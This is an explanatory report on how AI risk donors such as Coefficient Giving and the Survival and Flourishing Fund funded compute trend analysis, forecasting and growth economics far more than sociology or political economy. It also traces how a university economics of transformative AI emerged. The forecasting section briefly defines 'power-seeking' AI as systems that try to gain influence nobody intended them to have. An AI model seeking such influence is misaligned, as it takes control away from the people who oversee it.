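# Economics and Growth Modeling in AI Risk Philanthropy

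## The donors and the terms

AI risk donors are philanthropic funders whose stated aims include reducing the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They pay for technical safety research, policy work and training people to do both. They have also paid for economic models of very fast growth, data on the computing power used for AI, and forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Sociology, anthropology and political economy seem to have received much less money. Many of these donors have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good.

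### Who gives the money and who decides

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest of these donors, was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and its older reports still carry that name. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Most of the money still comes from the couple. The organization directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, attributed a little over $200 million of that to other donors.

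AI is one cause among more than a dozen there, and global health still gets very large sums. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced promises to that field worth $4.5 billion over three years. But the AI budget has grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Set the 2025 figure beside the rough estimates for other funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of who gives in the field, and Coefficient Giving supplied about seven of every ten dollars that year. (The list omits at least one sizable donor, the Future of Life Institute, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.)

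Coefficient Giving accepts applications, but its grantmakers find most projects through their own research or by encouraging groups they already fund to ask for more. The grantmaker investigates the proposal and then typically needs active approval from only one other person. In one case, staff approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation about the project, an institute that would bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth, so its grants probably depend a good deal on what the grantmakers already know, and a field that nobody on the staff follows has few ways to get funding.

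Coefficient Giving (2025) finds cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative when the goal is hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a global catastrophe. In those cases it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking proposals against one another. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a collection of the best-known reports by its researchers, opens with a warning that the organization has no institutional view on AI and that staff often disagree. The reports include several of the economic models at issue, so the largest donor has both written and funded parts of this literature.

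The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, relies instead on invited evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. Applicants normally need a "speculation grant" first, from one of a group of people chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund. Each recommender then draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. A recommender might think the first $100,000 for a small research group very valuable and the next $400,000 hardly worth giving. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described, an algorithm takes the recommenders in turn and assigns money according to each one's curves. Tallinn also has curves for how much to defer to each recommender, and he can adjust the final amounts.

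Under this procedure, a minority can secure a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI safety group. The Freedom Track, a special panel of three people, recommended nearly all of it; the main panel of six would have given $46,000. The Freedom Track and a second special panel, the Fairness Track, cover topics close to political economy. For 2026, the fund invited applications to both on how to keep AI from concentrating authority or wealth. The fund, which recommended $34 million in 2025, is small compared with Coefficient Giving.

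The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of powerful technology, makes its own grants and joined Tallinn in funding the second round in 2023. Much of its money came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021.

EA Funds pools gifts from donors of all sizes and lets specialists choose the grants. From 2017 it funded work on AI risk through the Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individuals and very young projects. In August 2026 EA Funds closed that fund and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, judged the old fund favorably in 2023, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* does not extend that judgment to the new fund, because the new fund has a different staff and a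 narrower remit.

Some of these fortunes now depend on AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from 19 November 2026, the day the company went public, that his stake would be worth billions. Austin Chen, who founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI, but gives no figures (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Donors whose wealth depends on AI have a financial interest in the same growth that the economic models are used to predict.

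### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI systems that took over most office work within twenty years would count. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined the term in 2016, when the organization was starting to fund work on AI risk. Because the definition is based on effects, it excludes a machine that could pass every examination but that nobody used, which is one reason people who began by worrying about software ended up reading growth theory.

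Explosive growth is growth of world output far above the historical rate, and writers often set the threshold at 30% a year. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years; at 30% it doubles in under three. Writers use the term loosely, however. Coefficient Giving's summary of its main report on the subject describes growth ten times as fast as the richest countries' rate of about 2% a year since 1900. That would be about 20% a year, with output doubling about every four years.

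Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. If a bakery with the same ovens and the same staff bakes a tenth more bread because someone has found a better way to schedule the dough, its total factor productivity has risen by a tenth. Economists usually write

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor, and α is the weight of capital, often about one third. A is total factor productivity. Nobody observes A directly. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder: if output grows 3% in a year, capital 3% and labor 1%, then capital accounts for one point of the growth and labor for about two thirds of a point, which leaves roughly 1.3% for A. Better technology ends up in that remainder, and so does anything the statisticians measured badly.

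Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 3 × 10^23. Companies buy compute as chips and electricity, so it has a price. Outsiders can estimate it from hardware and spending even when a company publishes little else.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined its length as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily do 100%. The length matters to donors because a short takeoff leaves little time to fund research or pass a law once the change is visible.

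### Four fields that go by the name of economics

People in AI risk philanthropy often use "economics" to mean four kinds of work, which differ in method and in how they could be shown to be wrong.

Growth theory is a branch of academic economics that studies why output rises over decades. In idea-based growth theory, long-run growth comes from new ideas, which come from research effort. Economists add AI to such a model by letting machines do some of the research. They may also use a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, to work out how output changes as machines take over more tasks. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, the one with the tenfold figure, draws on this tradition, and it came with published reviews by economists, some of them skeptical.

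Labor and institutional economics are as academic as growth theory, but more concerned with who gets what. Labor economists study wages, hiring and job loss. Institutional economists study how rules such as patents, contract law and collective bargaining change economic results. If a growth theorist calculates that output will triple, a labor economist will want to know whether a bookkeeper whose work has been automated ends up earning more or less.

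In compute trend analysis, researchers collect figures on chips, training runs and costs, fit a trend, and extend it. The research group Epoch AI does much of this work with funding from Coefficient Giving. In an influential early example, a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it might take to train a system able to do the hardest human work, and when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would bring that amount within reach of a company or a government.

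In probabilistic forecasting, people estimate the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and someone scores their estimates once the outcome is known. Karnofsky, for example, argued in a 2016 essay that there was a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would exist by 2036. Organizers of forecasting projects often recruit superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts.

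Compute trend analysis and probabilistic forecasting are not economics in the academic sense, because neither needs a theory of how firms, workers or markets behave. Compute trend analysis is closer to engineering statistics, and forecasting is closer to the psychology of judgment. They share a label with growth theory partly because all three produce a number or a curve over time, and partly because the same people move between them. Davidson's takeoff report combines compute trends with a growth model, and Epoch AI is adding programs on the economics of AI. But evidence for one of these methods is not evidence for another. Excellent data on chips cannot show that a growth model is right, and a forecaster's poor record does not count against the theory of ideas.

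The fields on the other side of the comparison are sociology, anthropology and political economy. Sociology studies how groups, organizations and social ties form and how they shape what people do. Anthropologists study human cultures and everyday practices, often by living for long periods among the people concerned. Political economy studies how power, institutions and economic interests shape one another. It overlaps with institutional economics but differs in emphasis. An institutional economist might measure how a patent law affects prices, while a political economist would ask who got the law passed.

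### The question

Did AI risk donors favor growth models, compute data and forecasts because the results fitted the decisions they had to make? Was that a good choice? The answers may differ, since a number can be convenient for a grantmaker and still be wrong.

Defenders of quantitative grantmaking answer that donors need numbers, even rough ones, to compare very different projects. Growth theorists add that only a formal model shows which assumptions lead to explosive growth and which rule it out. People who track compute make a simpler argument, that good data stay useful whichever theory turns out to be right. Labor and institutional economists object that AI will help or harm people through wages, ownership and law, and that donors can't infer any of these from a growth rate. Political economists and sociologists see the main danger in shifts of power, including gradual disempowerment,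 the idea that people could lose influence step by step as economies, states and cultures come to need them less. Critics of the forecasts object to their false precision, meaning that the numbers are more exact than the evidence or the model behind them allows. Some observers doubt that usefulness explains the pattern of funding and suspect that donors mostly funded the people and methods they already knew.

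## What the donors paid for

Compute trend analysis has probably received the most money from AI risk donors of the four kinds of work called economics, and most of that money has gone to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling about $47.8 million. The first was $1.96 million and the latest was $22.7 million, nearly half the total. Most of the money is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit, but some paid for specific projects, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn gave about $1.2 million more.

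When Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million in 2023, the stated purpose included helping to forecast the economic effects of advanced AI.

Neil Thompson's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has received four grants totaling about $20.3 million. The first, $550,688 from Open Philanthropy in November 2020, was for projects to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, gather data on the performance and compute use of machine learning, and estimate the cost of deep learning projects. The largest was $13.3 million over four years from March 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. Epoch's first grant, three months later, was about a seventh of that. Good Ventures lists another $2.9 million for Thompson's group in July 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology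 AI Trends and Impacts Research 2025* reports $3.6 million in 2025. These figures exclude grants to university economists who study transformative AI.

Although this is a lot of money for a small research field, it is a small amount by Coefficient Giving's standards. The $26.1 million it gave Epoch in 2026 was less than 3% of what it expected to commit to AI safety that year.

### Forecasting

Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015 and made forecasting a separate program in 2024. By May 2024, it had counted 22 grants worth over $26 million. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* reported 31 grants worth over $44 million.

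The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, has received the most money. It runs studies in which experts and superforecasters estimate risks, including those from AI. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* describes two grants totaling $6.3 million over three years to build a new forecasting platform and test different techniques. Open Philanthropy added $10.08 million in February 2025. It also gave the institute $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI, and a $75,000 prize for its write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

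Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events and build a track record, has received about $11.9 million in five grants. Open Philanthropy justified the largest, for $5.5 million, as a way to get better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, got $231,000 for a forecasting review on "power-seeking" AI, meaning systems that try to gain influence nobody meant them to have. Mantic, another company, got $610,000 to improve language models' forecasts and apply them to AI governance.

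The program gave $15.9 million in 2025 by one count, and the grant records make that plausible. The February grant to the Forecasting Research Institute and a $356,000 grant to the company FutureSearch account for about two-thirds of it, and the program's running total rose by roughly $18 million between May 2024 and some point in 2025. In its last call for applications, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the program planned to give another $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that help people forecast and reason. But Coefficient Giving wound the fund down in early 2026, while it was still reviewing the applications, and said it would finance fewer of them than it had announced.

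*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, puts effective altruist spending on forecasting much higher, at nearly $100 million. The essay does not itemize that sum, which includes investments in forecasting companies as well as grants. Open Philanthropy's own total accounts for a little under half of it. The rest may well have been spent, since other donors also gave and some forecasting grants belong to other programs, but nobody can check it from published records.

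Some of the $44 million had nothing to do with AI. Good Judgment, for example, received $75,500 for forecasts about COVID-19 and $150,000 for forecasts about bird flu. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, however, said in a reply to the essay that most of the institute's funding had gone to AI-focused projects or to automating forecasting research.

### Research by Open Philanthropy's own staff

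Open Philanthropy also paid for Cotra's and Davidson's reports, which they wrote as members of its staff between 2020 and 2023. Their salaries don't appear in a database of outside grants, so adding up the grants leaves out the research that the donor was closest to. Employing a few researchers for three or four years probably cost less than the 2022 MIT grant.

Some grantmaking material cites the in-house reports. In *Our view of alignment risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, Beckstead and Bergal set out background beliefs for applicants to an Open Philanthropy call for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend. One belief was that AI might plausibly do most productive work more cheaply than people later this century. In support, they cited Cotra's report, two of Davidson's and a series of essays by Karnofsky, but they warned that their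 view might not be the organization's.

Open Philanthropy occasionally paid outside organizations for this kind of research. In February 2023, it paid Epoch $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI (Open Philanthropy, *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations*).

### Looking for sociology

Grants in the other fields are harder to find because the databases sort grants by topic, not by academic discipline. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* had 2,289 entries in mid-2025, under headings such as "Farm Animal Welfare" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." A grant to a sociologist who studies AI would come under the second heading, alongside grants to people who build cybersecurity tests. Finding it would require reading grant titles and descriptions.

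Among about 50 grants for AI and related risks, most from the first half of 2025, no title mentions sociology, anthropology, political economy, or science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. These grants are a sample, and titles are a crude guide to content, but some of the titles name subjects as specific as zero-knowledge proofs, prompt injection attacks and computational complexity theory.

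The exceptions are small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $170,000 in 2025 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, according to *Grant to Epoch AI*, a page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects grant records. Responsible AI, as an academic subject, is between computer science and social science. Open Philanthropy's *University of Toronto Social Science Prediction Platform* describes a $40,000 grant for a website where social scientists predict the results of studies, so it is a forecasting grant despite having social science in its title.

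Another possible exception is the summer fellowship of Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which received $1.69 million in April 2025. The fellows are academics who study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* does not give their disciplines. Some may be social scientists, but the description would also fit biologists or physicists.

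Governance is where the real money for anything like political science has gone. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has political scientists on its staff, received about $6.2 million in the first half of 2025, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, received $8.3 million for a program on AI security and stability. Open Philanthropy also lists $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. These and the other large grants from roughly the same months compare as follows:

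| Compute and forecasting | Amount | Governance | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $12.7 million | Center for a New American Security | $8.3 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $10.1 million | GovAI | $6.2 million |
| Thompson's group at MIT | $3.6 million | Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million |
| FutureSearch | $0.4 million | Governance of AI Lab, Hebrew University | $2.7 million |
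| All four | about $27 million | All four | about $23 million |

The gap between the two totals depends on the date of one $4.1 million grant. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates it to February 2025, while Epoch's own list dates it to April 2024. With Epoch's date, the totals are almost equal. The governance column also leaves out several advocacy groups, such as Global Shield, which got $2.3 million.

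These donors did fund work on politics, including a good deal on what governments and AI companies should do. Much less of their money seems to have gone to research on who gains power from AI, how organizations behave under pressure, or how people live with the technology, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund has opened its two special tracks to work on concentrated power. Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals suggests the same emphasis. Open Philanthropy said the call covered technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis with threat modeling. Law is the only traditional academic discipline on that list. A political economist could have applied under strategic analysis, but would have had to infer that the category included their work.

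### What the records leave out

Grants to think tanks don't show which disciplines the people they pay come from. Open Philanthropy gave the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change $636,000 for papers, roundtables and policy briefings on AI governance, and gave the Center for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, $3 million in general support. Either group might have used the money to hire a sociologist rather than an economist. The same is true of GovAI and every other group that receives general support.

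A single grant can also span several fields. The first MIT grant paid for both growth economics and compute data, so strict accounting would split the $550,688 between them. Open Philanthropy's *San Jose State University AI Research* records $39,000 for a professor's work on both forecasting and governance. Another grant, described in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*, paid for a survey asking economists how likely world growth is to speed up significantly, which is both forecasting and growth economics. These overlaps make it harder to separate compute, forecasting and growth theory. They matter less for the comparison with sociology, because most of the overlapping fields are grouped together in it.

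Some payments never reach the public record. Open Philanthropy published a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for forecasts about machine learning, but noted that it does not normally publish pages for contractor agreements. It also recommends some projects to other philanthropists, whose grants may not appear in Good Ventures' database. One call for proposals mentioned more than 20 of these philanthropists, each giving far less than Open Philanthropy and most interested in only a narrow range of projects. Published grants can also be hard to find by topic. Open Philanthropy filed a $532,400 grant for Metaculus tournaments under AI risk, so a search of the forecasting program misses it. This problem will grow, since Coefficient Giving now makes its forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI.

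Donors outside AI risk have paid for social science on AI, much of it critical of the industry. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, give jointly through the Humanity AI fund. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call*, a blog post from a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that the fund's twelve grantees include the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that AI affects. The fund also planned a $10 million open call for summer 2026. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists $350,000 in 2025 for the AI Equity Lab at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A field that is nearly absent from the AI risk donors' records can therefore still have funding, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could reasonably have taken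 that into account.

Nobody seems to have published a full count of AI risk grants by discipline, so any estimate of the imbalance depends on how the governance organizations spent their money. If they spent a fifth of the $23 million in the table on sociology, anthropology and political economy, those fields got about $4.5 million in half a year, compared with $23 million to $27 million for compute and forecasting. If they spent half, which would be surprising given how they describe their work, those fields got about $11 million.

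## Building a university economics of transformative AI

AI risk donors have given university economists far less than they have given Epoch AI or the forecasters. Six grants, the first from 2016, total about $1.14 million, a little more than half of Epoch's first grant. This total excludes general funding for institutes where some of these economists worked. By late 2026 the economics of transformative AI had a research agenda, a volume of conference papers and a public statement signed by 16 Nobel laureates, among others. Either the grants had a large effect for their size or much of this would have happened without them.

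### The first grants

The earliest of the six grants went to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had just published *The Age of Em*, a book about a world with computer emulations of human brains. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* puts the grant at $277,435 over three years from June 2016, including $12,910 added a year later because releasing Hanson from teaching cost more than expected. Hanson proposed to assume that human-level AI would come from the slow accumulation of ordinary software, with no single company or state in control, and to work out the social consequences, ideally in a book.

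Open Philanthropy did not think this scenario was the most likely future. But it wanted more careful analysis of AI scenarios of any kind, believed Hanson would turn to other research without the money, and was fairly confident that nobody else would fund the work. Its main worry was that, in hindsight, the scenario would look like one it should have known was unlikely, for example because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. That worry was reasonable, since today's leading systems come from training very large neural networks rather than from accumulating hand-written programs. The other half of Hanson's assumption has held up better, as several companies are competing to build the most advanced systems.

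Five years later, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia wanted to turn a course he had tried out on his graduate students into a free online one. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $71,500 for the project, about 4% of what the fund gave in that round. The grant paid for Korinek's time, an assistant, video editing and guest lecturers. Explaining the grant, Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, wrote that she hoped the course would introduce "smart economists" to longtermist work, which gives great weight to the long-term future. She also noted that much of the AI forecasting that excited her was based in economics.

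Korinek was aiming for 50 students to finish the course that fall, and Bergal thought 50 was probably too few to include anyone who would become really excited by the material. She backed the course because later runs might do better.

Korinek announced the finished course on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The course covered the nature of intelligence, growth, labor markets, and how people could control highly intelligent algorithms. He already had ties to the donors' world. He had done research with GovAI for several years, and GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course* describes him as its economics and AI lead. The Future of Life Institute later gave $109,564 for his research on transformative AI, according to its *University of Virginia* (2025).

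### Courses, workshops and young economists

Open Philanthropy calls this kind of grantmaking "capacity-building". The grants bring people into a field and connect them, while other programs handle most of the research itself. In a call for proposals on AI risk, Open Philanthropy named technical alignment research, model evaluation and forecasting, governance and policy, information security, and the economics of AI as fields it wanted to build up. The list was open-ended, but economics was the only academic social science on it. One hypothetical project was a conference where economists would use the tools of their discipline to think rigorously about transformative AI.

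Open Philanthropy funded university courses through a separate program, *Course Development Grants*. It offered mid-career academics roughly $30,000 to $50,000 for summer salary, relief from other teaching, assistants and guest speakers, and asked them to teach the course at least three times if possible. One suggested topic was the effect of near-human-level AI on economic growth. Open Philanthropy also listed courses it had not funded but would have been excited to fund, including Korinek's.

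The method costs donors little because universities already pay most of the salaries. A professor with a semester's teaching relief can prepare a course, and some of the doctoral students who take it will soon be looking for a dissertation topic. A conference gives older economists a deadline and an audience for a paper they would otherwise have little reason to write. Participants only have to find the problem interesting, even if they don't share the donor's view of AI risk.

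Philip Trammell's career is the clearest case of the method working. As a doctoral student at Oxford, he was affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute, a research center funded by Open Philanthropy where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good. He and Korinek surveyed what economists already knew about growth under transformative AI, and Bergal read large parts of the survey before recommending Korinek's grant. In 2022 and 2023 he ran a summer course in Oxford on economic theory relevant to effective altruism. Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell* records his next step, a research post at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab under Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist well known for work on computers and productivity.

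At Stanford, Trammell organized a two-week summer course on the economics of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists a $165,000 gift for the course among its related grants. Trammell's *Stanford summer course economics of transformative AI* describes the course as in many ways an extension of the AI material from Oxford, meant mainly for economics graduate students and free for anyone accepted.

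According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, 48 students attended the course in August 2025, 32 of them in economics doctoral programs or about to start one. If the gift covered the whole cost, the course cost about $3,400 per student. Most of the 20 numbered lectures dealt with growth models and related theory, three covered AI safety and existential risk, and one covered AI governance. The reading list included several papers by Tom Davidson, whose reports Open Philanthropy had published. Students liked the course but wanted a session explaining AI itself and more on how the effects economists can measure today connect to the growth models. The lab did not run the course in 2026. Doctorates take years, so it is too early to know how many of the 32 will work on the subject.

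### The Asilomar workshop and the research agenda

Donors also approached economists who were already prominent. In 2024 Jaan Tallinn made the largest of the six grants, $400,000 to Stanford for Brynjolfsson's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists the gift. The committee seeks out its own grantees and does not take applications. The gift was about 2% of the $16.6 million listed that year, which also included $75,000 for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that attracts many social scientists.

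In March 2024, economists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to discuss transformative AI. Open Philanthropy may well have paid for part of the meeting. Its *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* describes a $120,000 gift for a workshop on the economic and societal impacts of transformative AI, co-organized by Brynjolfsson's lab. The description fits the meeting but does not name Asilomar.

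The meeting fed into a research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto. In a November 2024 draft, they thanked the Asilomar participants for their suggestions, Trammell for research assistance and the Stanford lab for funding. They set out 16 questions, from what will limit output when machines can do most work to how people will keep a sense of purpose.

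*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) organizes the subject into nine "Grand Challenges." Two of them, decision-making power and geoeconomics, are directly about power. The other seven are growth, innovation, the distribution of income, the spread of information, safety, people's well-being and transition dynamics.

The draft's section on decision-making starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can collect all the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among shopkeepers, carpenters and farmers. If AI can collect and process much of that knowledge cheaply, large firms or governments might make decisions that only markets could make before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that economic concentration often leads to political concentration, and that a central system could be more efficient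 and still erode people's liberty. They also ask, under the draft's geopolitics heading, whether large technology companies will capture their regulators and how AI will affect authoritarian governments.

Institutions come up under other headings too. Income distribution includes what happens to job-based health insurance and pensions. Safety includes races in which companies or countries cut corners because others bear much of the risk. Transition dynamics covers the move from today's institutions to new ones.

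The agenda covers a fair amount of what political economists study, so a donor who funded economics may still have gotten a field that studies power. But the methods the draft proposes are theoretical models, new economic indicators, measures of welfare, assessments of individual tasks and simulations with AI agents. These suit a question such as whether AI favors large retailers over small shops, but are less suited to finding out why a regulator gives way to a company, which usually takes interviews, documents and a good knowledge of the people involved.

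### The 2025 conference

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization whose working papers and meetings are central to American economics, held a conference on the subject at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek organized it. Authors had 20 minutes to present, an assigned critic had 10 to respond, and questions took 20.

*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) reproduces the instructions to participants. Brynjolfsson asked them to "suspend disbelief", assume that millions of copies of an AI as capable as the best human minds already exist, and work out the implications for their own specialty. This is a clever way to recruit skeptics, because an economist can write a serious paper on how such AI would affect taxes without believing that it will arrive. It also means that the papers'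 existence is not evidence that such AI will arrive.

The conference produced a volume of 16 studies, several of which concern power or institutions. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton find that when countries import AI from a few dominant sellers, workers could lose jobs while high prices reduce what everyone can buy. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue that contract law and market oversight would need redesigning once AI agents trade with one another. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig examine the Hayek problem and conclude that AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets. The editors write that the main question of political economy would then be who controls the AI.

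### How much of this the donors caused

The conference itself is poor evidence of AI risk donors' influence. NBER credits support from Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a long-standing funder of science and economics, neither of which is an AI risk donor. The NBER program behind the event began with Sloan money and had been running for years by then.

The dates are also evidence against a large role for the donors. NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, when only one of the six grants, Hanson's, had been made. The book from that conference has a chapter on AI and growth by three leading growth economists, and another by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI, incomes and unemployment. Korinek and Stiglitz released theirs as a working paper in January 2018, more than three years before the Long-Term Future Fund paid for Korinek's course.

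Korinek gives a different reason for his interest. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) writes that he had studied the subject for nearly a decade as he watched the progress of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. After chatbots became popular in 2022, economists hardly needed grants to draw their attention to AI. Other funding was also available. The University of Virginia supported Korinek's new research center, according to its article *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People*. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* reports that another Stanford institute and the Project Liberty Institute backed the lab's volume of essays on transformative AI.

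The donors' influence is easier to see in the ideas. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their definition of transformative AI from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, and they cited Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth for the threshold of 30% a year. To show how fast expectations were changing, they cited Metaculus, where the median date for general AI had moved from 2062 to 2032 in about four years. Open Philanthropy's own staff, not university grantees, wrote the essay and the growth report, and its forecasting money helped support Metaculus.

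Donors also paid for meetings to discuss these ideas. The Future of Life Institute funded Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024. The *Conference Report* says that 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters attended, including people from Stanford, MIT, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and that they worked through three scenarios for AI's capabilities.

Donors seem to have helped the field start earlier and shaped what it covers, though they probably did not create it. Economists would almost certainly have written about AI and jobs after 2022 anyway, but they might have been slower to study full automation. It is hard to imagine a summer school for economics students spending two lectures on growth and human extinction without Trammell and the people who funded his work.

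The sums were small enough that any large donor could have funded a similar program for sociologists. But the money worked partly because economics already had growth models that could incorporate AI, a national organization that held conferences on it, and a few researchers, such as Korinek and Trammell, who knew the donors and shared some of their concerns. A program for sociologists might have needed more groundwork.

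### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, published a short statement on AI and the economy. AI risk donors had supported the work of at least two of the four, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Buie-Moltz (2026) notes in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that Korinek was by then on leave at Anthropic.

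The statement claims that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, with risks such as large-scale job losses and benefits such as much higher living standards. It therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start now to study the change and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

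More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including the 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* names Daron Acemoglu, Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the signatories. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Within days, close to 2,000 people had signed.

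The signatures show that it is now respectable for an economist to worry publicly about a very large change in the economy within a decade. In 2016, Open Philanthropy doubted that anyone else would pay Hanson to think about AI scenarios.

The signatures do not show that the signers expect explosive growth, since the statement hedges both of its factual claims with "may" or "could." They also do not show much concern about catastrophe, since the only risk the statement names is job displacement, not human extinction or loss of control over AI. Bergal had hoped to bring economists to longtermist work, and some may have come, but the statement that hundreds of economists agreed on is about jobs and living standards.

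Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the statement's broad support to its "tight and vague" wording. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act before they had any idea what they were doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that steering was the first priority because AI companies were in effect trying to replace people in meaningful work. They disagree about whether governments can improve on what companies would do anyway, and neither argument depends on a growth forecast. Signing the statement does not commit anyone to a particular policy.

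Economists also disagree about jobs, the one risk the text mentions. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains (summarized in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The text is compatible with all three views.

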